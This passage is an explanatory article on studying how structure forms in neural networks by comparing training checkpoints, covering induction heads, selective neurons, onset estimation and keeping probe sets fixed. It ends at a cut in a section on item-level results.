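# Tracking how internal structure forms in neural networks by comparing training checkpoints

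## What is checkpoint-based analysis, and why study a model before it is finished?

Researchers use checkpoint-based analysis to find out how the internal structure of a neural network forms. They save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, then run the same inputs through each one and compare what happens inside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of AI models, distinguishes two reasons for doing this. Some researchers want to explain how a mechanism arises, changes or disappears during training. Others use the changes as evidence about the model, for instance to decide between two explanations of the same behaviour.

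### Training and its two clocks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. They start out random, and training corrects them a little at a time. For a language model, the training program draws a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. The program then computes a loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weights a short way in that direction:

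w(t+1) = w(t) − η · ∇L(w(t))

L is the loss on the current batch, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Practical training methods refine this rule but keep its basic form. Each update is called a step, and a checkpoint is a file that stores the weights w(t) for one value of t.

Researchers can measure progress through training in steps or in tokens. The two measures are proportional in Pythia, a family of open language models that many checkpoint studies use, because every step uses a batch of about 2.1 million tokens. Step 1,000 therefore falls at about 2.1 billion tokens and the last step, 143,000, at about 300 billion. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses all 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model: step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000.

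In other model families, the same step number can correspond to different amounts of training text. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) notes that the OPT models, an older open family, used different batch sizes at different model sizes, so they reached the same 300 billion tokens after different numbers of steps. Step counts can also restart during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints of OLMo 3, another open model, that run to step 1,413,814 in the first stage of training and then begin again in the second and the third, so "step 1,000" refers to three different sets of weights. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several families and samples them by tokens instead, taking about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens. Token counts are also an imperfect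 measure of training progress, because how much a model has changed depends on the number and size of its updates as well as on how much text it has been trained on.

A checkpoint also differs from a model that has completed its training on the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken at 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models whose entire runs were 20 or 40 billion tokens long. The checkpoints did consistently worse on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning. Unlike the checkpoints, the finished models had gone through a complete learning-rate schedule, the planned course of η over a run. A weakness at step 20,000 may therefore be due to the unfinished schedule rather than a limit on what a model can learn from that much text.

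The seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, mainly the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can learn the same ability but implement it in different components.

### What there is to look at inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Unlike the weights, they depend on the input. Barez and colleagues describe each layer as two successive additions to the running vector h:

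h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each token position separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query and compares it with keys from that position and earlier ones. It scores each pair by taking the dot product of the query and key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors, the values, bringing the result to the query's position. The weights form a grid that shows which tokens the head draws on, and researchers can often recognise a head's function from it.

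Every attention head exists at step 0, so when a checkpoint study reports that a structure "appears", an existing component has begun to behave in a particular way.

### The basic design, and two things called a probe

Researchers choose a set of inputs D and a measurement m, then compute m(w(t), D) for the weights w(t) saved at each step t. For example, D might contain sentences with a missing verb, and m might be the probability that the model gives to the grammatical form. If m rises between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the cause must be a change in the weights, since the sentences and the scoring method stayed the same. But a thousand updates may have altered every weight in the model, so the curve shows when m changed but not which weight changes caused it.

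Researchers use the word "probe" both for the inputs and for one kind of measurement, which causes confusion. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses both senses close together: its "external probes" are fixed sets of 200 diagnostic examples, while its "linear probes" are small statistical models trained to predict the correct next token from the final layer's activations. These models are trained afresh at each checkpoint on 80 per cent of the examples and tested on the rest. Calling the inputs a "probe set" and the trained model a "probing classifier" is clearer.

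A probe set stays fixed during the experiment, but a probing classifier is itself trained, so a curve of its scores depends on the classifier's fit as well as on the model. *The Geometric Anatomy* uses a probing classifier to look for checkpoints where the classifier can extract an answer that the model cannot yet produce. Such a gap would show that the information is present, but not that the model later uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a sufficiently flexible classifier can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. They recommend simple classifiers and a comparison with random labels.

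### Saphra's argument

Most work on the insides of neural networks examines only the finished model. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models train, objects to this habit and likens it to explaining animals without evolution. Her opening example is the cuckoo, which dupes other birds into feeding its chicks. Europeans long took these birds for generous hosts, and the deception is hard to recognise without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved. Saphra grants that training is not literally evolution, but argues that in both cases an observer who sees only the end state can easily supply a purpose that was never there.

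An attention head whose attention pattern follows a sentence's grammar may look useful even if the finished model doesn't rely on it. The head may have done a job early in training and then lost it, like the human tailbone, or the pattern may be a side effect that never did anything. It may also have been a necessary step toward a structure that formed later. Researchers may not be able to distinguish these histories from the final weights alone.

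Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions, such as disabling the head to see how the model's behavior changes, but she doubts that the usual interventions are enough. They tend to make small changes to particular units, so they miss interactions between features. They also put the model in conditions it did not meet in training, where it may behave erratically whether or not the disabled part belonged to its main strategy.

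One of her examples concerns syntax. Researchers have found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree have similar activations, and inferred that the model represents the tree. But words close together in the tree can also be words that often occur together, as "football" and "match" do and "uncle" and "football" do not, so word frequencies could produce the same similarity. Evidence from training favors the grammatical explanation, at least for some models. These models encode local information first, and they learn long-distance dependencies more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases.

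Another comes from her own research. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface, but the same clusters would have appeared if some runs were merely slower than others. Only intermediate checkpoints could distinguish between these explanations. In those checkpoints, models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some other models moved to the better cluster.

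Saphra does not reject the study of finished models, which can establish that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information remains accessible. She proposes only that anyone who analyses a trained model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints, which she says takes little extra effort. She suggests that some structure may be vestigial but does not demonstrate a case. She mentions selective neurons among the patterns whose usefulness is doubtful, and they have since become the standard example of vestigial structure.

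### Selective neurons

A class-selective neuron in an image classifier responds strongly to one class of picture, such as dogs, and weakly to the others. Such neurons looked like natural units of explanation, because a researcher could say in a word what each one was for. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured the property with an index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

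Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its mean activation for all the other classes, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

Earlier researchers had mostly tested selective neurons by ablation, which means setting a neuron's output to zero in the trained network, and their results conflicted. Leavitt and Morcos explain that this test is weak because if several neurons do the same work, removing one doesn't show whether they matter. Ablation also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. So they added a term to the training loss, −α times the network's average selectivity, which let them push selectivity down (negative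 α) or up (positive α).

In ResNet18, a convolutional image network trained on Tiny ImageNet, setting α = −1 cut mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25 per cent at α = 5. At α = −1, the most selective combination of neurons that could be found also became less selective, so the selectivity had not just spread from single neurons to combinations of them. In two other networks, reducing selectivity did not improve accuracy but did little harm. ResNet20 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

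These results didn't explain why networks develop so many selective neurons if they do as well or better with fewer. To find out, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, measured selectivity during training in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a larger network of the same type, on the ImageNet collection for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and computed the index after each epoch. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell within a few epochs and stayed roughly level. It remained high in the last group of layers, which has to sort images into classes.

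Ranadive and colleagues then tested whether the early peak in selectivity was useful. Strongly suppressing selectivity (α = −20) in the early and middle layers from epoch 0 onward made the network clearly less accurate, while starting the same suppression at epoch 1 or later made almost no difference. Ablation gave similar but less clear evidence. Removing the most selective neurons did more harm in the early epochs than in later ones, but removing random neurons did even more harm at every epoch. They conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from a brief period in which they were useful.

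The strength of the penalty largely explains why suppression from the start helped in one study and hurt in the other. Leavitt and Morcos found gains at mild settings and losses beyond about α = −3.5, and Ranadive and colleagues saw hardly any effect at α = −1. The later study also found that a penalty strong enough to do damage does so only if it acts during the first epoch.

The explanation still has gaps. A penalty of that size might disturb a barely trained network in ways unrelated to selectivity, and a network slowly recovers if the penalty is removed after a few epochs, so the early peak is not indispensable. It is also unclear why the peak helps. The paper reports that early and late layers have similar activations at first, and speculates that late layers get crude class signals from early ones. All of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Even so, the vestige hypothesis could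 not have been produced or tested by examining only the final network.

### The wider case for studying training, and its opponents

In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, turn this kind of reasoning into a programme for the whole field. The title borrows a film-making phrase to describe the habit of repairing a model's faults after training instead of asking how they arose. They propose three signs of progress, in order of difficulty: predicting a property of a model before its training ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing training so that it reliably produces the desired properties. None of these abilities alone amounts to understanding, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it.

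The paper uses selective neurons as a warning, but it overstates the case by saying that they proved to damage performance. That was true at the levels of selectivity that ResNet18 learned on its own, but in the other two networks the neurons were mostly unnecessary. A better argument for saving checkpoints is a result the paper cites on memorisation, the verbatim storage of training text. Intermediate checkpoints were better predictors of what the final model would memorise than smaller, fully trained models were.

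Biderman and colleagues argue, against those who think engineering is enough, that the field needs a theory of training. They accept that systems keep improving through large experiments, benchmarks and repairs, but say that without a theory nobody can foresee failures, and that what works at one scale is a poor guide to the next. Their argument depends on whether studying training can do better, and so far it has had few successes. The clear one is scaling laws, which forecast a model's loss from its size and computing budget. An attempt to predict which particular sequences a large model will memorise fell short, as the paper describing it reports. According to Barez and colleagues, no published system yet monitors a large training run and corrects it from end to end.

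Other sceptics think that networks are too complex, and training too random, for any meaningful theory. The paper concedes that theories of AI may remain approximate and limited to particular domains, but replies that thermodynamics and genetics use statistics to deal with highly random processes. This seems right, but it shows only that randomness doesn't rule out a theory in principle, not that the properties people care about follow regular patterns.

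Barez and colleagues also consider the proposal to hand research over to AI systems, even if humans cannot understand the findings, so long as the models improve. They object that this confuses optimisation with understanding. They are more sympathetic to safety researchers and agree that deployed models need repairs now, but they blame recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on the habit of repairing models after training. Testing that causal claim requires models that were trained differently. The closest thing to such a test in the paper is an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the knowledge, and later fine-tuning could not easily add it, whereas removing knowledge after training may only suppress the behaviour.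 It is not yet known whether such filtering remains effective and affordable for the largest models.

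## How is such a study carried out, step by step?

To find when a structure forms during training, researchers first define it precisely enough for a program to detect. They then choose a fixed set of inputs, decide when to save checkpoints, measure the structure at every checkpoint, estimate when it first appears, and compare that point with the loss curve. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) did this for 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They studied induction heads, which are a convenient example because their job is simple. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

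### Defining the structure so that a program can detect it

In the sequence A B C A B ?, each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The natural guess for the next token is C, because C followed B last time. A transformer can arrive at C with two attention heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. Position 3 holds C, and now also carries the information that B came just before.
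2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the B at position 5. The key at position 3 matches this query, so the head attends to position 3.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds there and raises the logit of C, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

A standard one-layer model can't do this. A head computes each attention score from the contents of two positions, and nothing at position 3 indicates that B came before C unless an earlier head has copied that information there.

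In an earlier paper, the Anthropic group used "induction head" loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues needed a stricter definition to compare dozens of models, and they could not yet read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers. They therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head could pass the test just by attending to words that would fit well next.

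A behavioural definition specifies what a head does but not how it does it. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the position where the current token last occurred and the induction head uses that position to attend to the one after it. Heads using either mechanism would pass the test, so the scores might not change if a model switched from one to the other during training.

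The prefix-matching score turns the first half of the definition into a number. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, take a random sequence of n tokens, repeat it once, and compute for each head:

PS = (1/n) · Σ α(i, i − (n − 1)), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

Here α(i, j) is the attention weight that position i gives to position j. The sum runs over the second copy of the sequence, and for each token in it the formula picks out the weight on the token that followed its first occurrence. With the sequence A B C A B C, n is 3, and the calculation for one head at two checkpoints might look like this (the numbers are invented):

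| Position | Token | Position an induction head would attend to | Weight at an early checkpoint | Weight at a later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | 2 (B) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 5 | B | 3 (C) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 6 | C | 4 (A) | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| **Score** | | | **0.21** | **0.70** |

The early weights come from a head that spreads its attention evenly over every available position, so a score of 0.21 here is what chance would give. Longer sequences lower the chance score. Aoyama and colleagues used 50 tokens repeated once, for which even attention scores about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues used 25 tokens, repeated so that they appear four times, and averaged over ten such sequences. Aoyama and colleagues also trained some models that could process only very short texts, so they simulated random attention to find the score needed to beat chance at the 1 per cent level. That score was 0.72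 for a model limited to 4 tokens, 0.35 for 8 tokens and 0.16 for 16.

The score is continuous, and the definition has no cut-off. Olsson and colleagues describe two heads in their largest model that they count as induction heads. One copies text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other helps to translate between English, French and German, and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. A researcher who required 0.5 on both scores would exclude the translation head and might get a different onset, so researchers have to settle the criterion before they look at the curves.

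### Measuring the behaviour that the structure might explain

Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning, the ability of a model to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability separately from the heads:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

Both losses are averages over many texts. If the loss is 3.1 nats at the 50th token and 2.7 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. A more negative score is better, but Olsson and colleagues reverse the subtraction when they report the timing, and write of "0.4 nats of in-context learning".

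Many researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The loss-based score doesn't depend on a choice of task, but for the same reason it doesn't isolate any particular skill. The positions 50 and 500 are arbitrary, but Olsson and colleagues reached the same conclusions with other positions they tried.

Because the score is a difference, it can stay the same while both of its terms change. A later checkpoint with losses of 2.6 and 2.2 also scores −0.4, although it predicts much better at both positions and may use a different mechanism. The score can even improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in small models, and for most heads that were not induction heads, this seemed to increase in-context learning. Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens from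 either general knowledge or the context, so a model that loses some general knowledge gains more from the context.

### Fixing the probe set before looking

For the loss measurements, Olsson and colleagues drew 10,000 texts at random from the dataset, each 512 tokens long, and ran them all through every checkpoint of every model. They averaged the losses at each position, which gave 512 numbers per checkpoint, and took the 50th and the 500th. They also picked one random position in each text and used the same positions for all models. This gave 10,000 individual losses per checkpoint, which they used to compare the overall behaviour of different models.

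A researcher who chooses the texts after seeing some results can easily, without meaning to, pick those that make the transition look sharpest. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* would be such a text, because it repeats a few unusual names many times. Olsson and colleagues use it only as an illustration and call it anecdotal. They compared each token's loss before and after the transition and found that most of the changes involved repetition. The model became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

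That new mistake is better evidence for induction than the improvement. Many kinds of learning could improve the prediction of a repeated name, but few would make the model worse exactly where the text departs from its earlier pattern.

### Deciding when to save

Researchers have to choose the save schedule before training starts, because they can recover unsaved weights only by training again. An even schedule is best when they know roughly when the change will happen. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and saved every 50 steps, for 200 checkpoints per model. Anthropic had trained the larger models for several purposes and saved them whenever the step count doubled. For these, the study used steps 32, 64, 128 and so on up to 131,072, plus one or two final saves, or 14 to 15 checkpoints per model. With a doubling schedule, researchers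 can date any change to within a factor of two, whether it happens at step 100 or step 100,000.

Aoyama and colleagues combined the two ideas. They trained each of their models on 1 billion tokens and placed 30 checkpoints as follows:

- at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens;
- every million tokens from 1 million to 9 million;
- every 10 million from 10 million to 90 million;
- every 100 million from 100 million to 1 billion.

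Neighbouring checkpoints are at most a factor of two apart, and only about 11 per cent apart towards the end of each range.

Researchers studying a public model can use only the checkpoints its developers released. Pythia's are dense early in training and sparse later. Aoyama and colleagues note that OLMo's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the first comes after about 4 billion tokens, probably too late to capture induction heads forming. Pythia was the only public family they found with early enough checkpoints. OLMo 3's checkpoints are also about 4 billion tokens apart. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports an interval of about 210 billion tokens for Apertus, an open multilingual model.

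The effect of these choices is easiest to see for a single onset. Aoyama and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the onset from batch size and text length, and for Pythia's settings it gives roughly step 390, or 0.82 billion tokens. If induction heads began to form at 0.82 billion tokens in each of the runs below, this is how closely the saved checkpoints could locate the event:

| Training run | Save schedule | Checkpoints on either side of 0.82 billion tokens |
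|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's small models | every 50 steps | about 0.80 and 0.85 billion |
| Models trained by Aoyama and others | 30 checkpoints, as listed above | 0.8 and 0.9 billion |
| Anthropic's larger models | at each doubling of the step count | 0.54 and 1.07 billion |
| Pythia | powers of two to 512, then every 1,000 steps | 0.54 and 1.07 billion |
| OLMo | every 1,000 steps | none before 4 billion |
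| Apertus | about every 210 billion tokens | none before 210 billion |

### When a whole transition falls between two checkpoints

Suppose that a run saves every 1,000 steps, with 2.1 million tokens per step. Between steps 1,200 and 1,600, the prefix-matching score of its best head climbs steadily from 0.02 to 0.62. The researcher sees only the saved checkpoints:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 |
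| 2,000 | 0.62 |
| 3,000 | 0.63 |

A plotting program will join these points with straight lines, making a change that took 400 steps appear to take 1,000. If the criterion is a score of 0.3, the line crosses it at step 1,467, but this estimate comes from assuming a steady rise between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head actually passed 0.3 at about step 1,387, and the same three points would fit a head that formed within 20 steps of either end of that interval. The researcher can report only that the onset came after step 1,000 and no later than step 2,000, or between 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

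Intervals also limit what researchers can conclude about the order in which structures form. If a previous-token head is likewise missing at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, they can't tell whether it formed before the induction head, as the mechanism would suggest, or at the same time. They can order two onsets only if the intervals don't overlap.

Wide checkpoint spacing weakens the evidence from Anthropic's larger models. Olsson and colleagues place the transition between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, but the four smaller models in that series have only one checkpoint in this window, at about 4.3 billion tokens. The neighbouring checkpoints are at 2.1 and 8.6 billion. When induction heads and in-context learning appear "together" in these models, they appear between the same two checkpoints, which can be billions of tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that coincidence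 in time is weaker evidence with only 15 checkpoints. Their small models provide much stronger evidence because they have about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens, where the reported transition for that series occurs.

If a structure is already present at the first checkpoint, researchers can tell only that it formed by then. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as malice or flattery. Adding such a vector to the activations makes the model's text show more of the trait. The researchers found usable vectors within the first 0.22 per cent of OLMo 3's training, or about 13 billion tokens. In Apertus, the vectors already worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. These figures don't show that OLMo 3 developed the vectors sooner, since Apertus may have had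 them just as early.

A measurement can also fail at early checkpoints. To extract a persona vector, Moskvoretskii and colleagues need the model to write coherent text that displays the trait, and the earliest OLMo 3 checkpoints could not. They mark these checkpoints as having no value, which is better than plotting a zero, because a zero would suggest that the vector was absent. They call their dates "lower bounds", but they also say the vectors may have formed earlier, so each date is an upper bound on when the vector formed.

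### Measuring every checkpoint

A script loads each checkpoint in turn, runs the probe set, computes the scores, and stores them with the step and token counts. It should score every head at every checkpoint, including heads that are not induction heads in the finished model, since some may have been induction heads earlier in training.

Olsson and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each head in their small models. For the larger models, they plotted a sample of 100 heads, chosen to favour those with high scores. Aoyama and colleagues instead tracked the highest score of any head in the model. This maximum detects the first induction head wherever it forms. However, different heads may have the highest score at different checkpoints, so a smooth curve doesn't show that one head improved smoothly. Because the scores are noisy, the maximum over many heads also lies above the chance level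 for a single head.

Scores alone can't show that the model relies on the heads, so Olsson and colleagues repeated the loss measurements with individual heads removed, more than 50,000 times in all. They first ran the model and recorded its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads held to the recorded patterns. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning depended on the induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training.

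Freezing the patterns hides a head's effect on where other heads attend. An induction head depends on the previous-token head to form its attention pattern, but the second run supplies that pattern ready-made, so removing the previous-token head does little damage. The test also takes a lot of compute, because larger models have more heads to remove and each run requires more computation. Olsson and colleagues did not apply it to the larger models, for which the evidence is mostly based on timing.

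### Estimating the onset

Researchers use several rules to turn a curve into a date. They can take the first checkpoint at which the score passes a threshold, or the point where the curve is steepest. Aoyama and colleagues prefer a third method. They fit a line made of three straight segments, one for the early period when the score stays near zero, one for the rapid rise and one for the plateau. In symbols:

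f(t) = a + b₁t + (b₂ − b₁) · max(0, t − k₁) + (b₃ − b₂) · max(0, t − k₂)

The slopes of the segments are b₁, b₂ and b₃, and the line bends at the "knots" k₁ and k₂. A program searches for the values that bring the line closest to the measured scores. The onset is k₁, where the flat part ends and the rise begins.

The three rules can give quite different dates for the same curve. Here is an invented one, with a checkpoint every 100 steps:

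| Step | 0 to 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 | 1,000 to 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

A threshold of 0.1 puts the onset at step 600, and a threshold of 0.3 puts it at step 700. The curve is steepest between steps 700 and 800. A least-squares fit of the three-segment line has its first knot at about step 550. All of these dates are valid, but they mark different points. The knot marks the beginning of the rise, the steepest point marks its middle, and a threshold marks when the curve reaches a level the researcher chose. Two studies of identical models could therefore report dates 200 steps apart if one used knots and the other used steepest slopes.

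The fitted knot needs no threshold, and because it uses the whole curve, one noisy checkpoint affects it less. But it can fall between two checkpoints, as it does here, which may make it look more precise than the data allow. The estimate of step 550 depends on the assumption that the rise was straight. The fit also depends on the horizontal axis, because a rise that is straight when plotted against steps is curved when plotted against their logarithm. Finally, the program will return a knot even for a curve that never rises, so Aoyama and colleagues first had to decide whether induction heads had formed at all. They excluded the models limited to 4, 8 or 16 tokens because their scores did not exceed chance.

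The choice of measurement can also affect when a change appears to happen during training. Alongside the scores for individual heads, Aoyama and colleagues measured how often the whole model completes a repeated sequence correctly. This accuracy rose slightly later than the prefix-matching score. It counts a prediction as correct only when the right token is the model's first choice, so that token could climb from last place among 50,257 to second without changing the accuracy. The average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the heads formed.

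They also repeated six of their training settings with two more seeds each, and the onsets agreed closely. That makes a fluke unlikely, but repeating runs with the same save schedule can't reveal an error caused by the gaps between checkpoints.

### Setting the onset beside the loss curve

The last step is to compare the onset with other changes in the model. Olsson and colleagues found that in models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. It then stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. The heads' prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. In the one-layer model, induction heads never formed and in-context learning stayed weak.

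The training loss has a visible bump at the same time. Loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but in this window it briefly falls faster again before levelling off. Olsson and colleagues found no other part of training where this happens. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a change has to affect a great many predictions to be visible. Learning arithmetic, for example, would barely show. Among the small models, the loss curves of the deeper ones also first separate from the one-layer model's curve at the bump.

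The window is approximate. Olsson and colleagues set its edges by how fast the in-context learning score was changing, so it marks when the behaviour changed, not when the heads formed. Their figure of 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models only partly overlaps with the general window. Other studies have reported onsets as early as 64 million tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues attribute much of the variation to batch size and text length.

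A researcher who finds a bump should check whether something in the training schedule could have caused it. In the small models, the developers reduced weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls the weights towards zero, at about 5 billion tokens. This left a slight kink in every loss curve, but well after the transition. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, is harder to rule out because it lasted until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the transition window for the small models. Olsson and colleagues mention this overlap but don't pursue it. The best evidence against warm-up as the cause is that the one-layer model went through the same warm-up and shows no bump. Warm-up alone therefore doesn't produce the transition, although it may influence when the transition happens.

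The data could also have caused the transition. All models trained on the same dataset received the same texts in the same order, and each model was trained only once, so an unusual stretch of text could have affected many of them at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than 34 independent results would be. To test this, Olsson and colleagues trained another set of small models only on internet books, and the transition appeared there too.

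"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identifies a common cause as its main concern. When induction heads form, a model may be learning how to make its layers work together in general, and both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning may depend on that. Saving checkpoints more often could not rule this out, because both would still appear at the same time. The researchers therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, and in-context learning also improved earlier. They are still more confident that induction heads account for most in-context learning at the transition than at the end of training, since other mechanisms could take over later without changing the in-context learning score.

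## What must stay the same from one checkpoint to the next?

A curve plotted across checkpoints describes the weights only if the probe set and the measurement stay the same, and both can change by accident. For example, somebody might update a software library, a script might draw a new random sample, or the scoring program might reject answers in an unexpected format. The training run also includes scheduled changes, such as a falling learning rate, which careful measurement can't remove.

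### How a changed probe set imitates learning

Suppose that a model answers 90 per cent of easy items and 40 per cent of hard items correctly, and that neither figure changes between two checkpoints. The overall score still depends on the mixture of items:

- half easy, half hard: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 per cent
- 70 per cent easy, 30 per cent hard: 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75 per cent

A researcher who tests the earlier checkpoint on the first mixture and the later one on the second will see a 10-point gain even though the model learned nothing between the two. Plotting easy and hard items separately shows the mistake, because both lines are flat.

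Drawing new items for every checkpoint causes a milder form of the same problem. If the true accuracy is 70 per cent and each sample has 200 items, the standard error of one score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), about 3.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4.6 points, so a change of 5 points could easily be chance. If the 200 items stay the same, an unusually easy sample raises both scores, and much of this error cancels when they are compared.

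The scoring program can also alter the probe set by dropping unreadable answers. Suppose the set has 50 easy and 50 hard items, and an early checkpoint gives readable answers to all the easy items but only 10 of the hard ones. If 49 of those 60 answers are correct, the checkpoint scores 82 per cent. A later checkpoint with the same accuracy on each kind of item, but readable answers to all 100, scores 65 per cent. The score falls by 17 points because the model has learned to answer in the right format. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the share of readable answers at each checkpoint and comparing scores only on items that every checkpoint answered readably.

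The safest way to freeze a probe set is to save the exact token sequences in a file and load that file for every checkpoint. Researchers can also record a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single character.

### Why the items should be varied and new to the model

Test items that appear in the training data can produce a false onset. A model may memorise an item when training reaches that text, which raises the model's score at that step even if its general ability has not changed. Researchers should therefore write new items or check whether their existing ones appear in the training data.

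They should also take the items from several kinds of text, because a neuron can seem to represent different things in different texts even when the model hasn't changed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an older Google language model. They tried to find out what single neurons in its last layer represent by looking at the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded to historical events in sentences that began with a date. In novels, it responded to characters taking an object out of a pocket or case.

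To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources. Two people looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set was random or contained a neuron's top-scoring sentences. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-scoring sets, but in only 14 per cent of the random ones. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they depended on the source, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

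Random directions in activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did (82 per cent). Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so each has different sentences at its edge. Some directions do have a stable meaning. In any one source, 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-word pairs tested had a word that became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, but this held in all four sources for only 1.9 per cent of pairs.

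If a checkpoint study switched from Quora to Wikipedia halfway through, neuron 221 would seem to change function. Keeping the probe set fixed prevents that error, but a study that used only Quora would still label the neuron a song detector at every checkpoint. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings are less prone to the illusion, partly because its prompts come from at least two sources within a large mixed dataset. It concedes that a neuron could still appear consistent if its strongest activations all occurred in one kind of text.

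### Why item-level results matter

An average score can stay the same between checkpoints even when the model fails a completely different set of items. On a 100-item test, if one checkpoint fails items 1 to 50 and the next fails items 51 to 100, both score 50 per cent.

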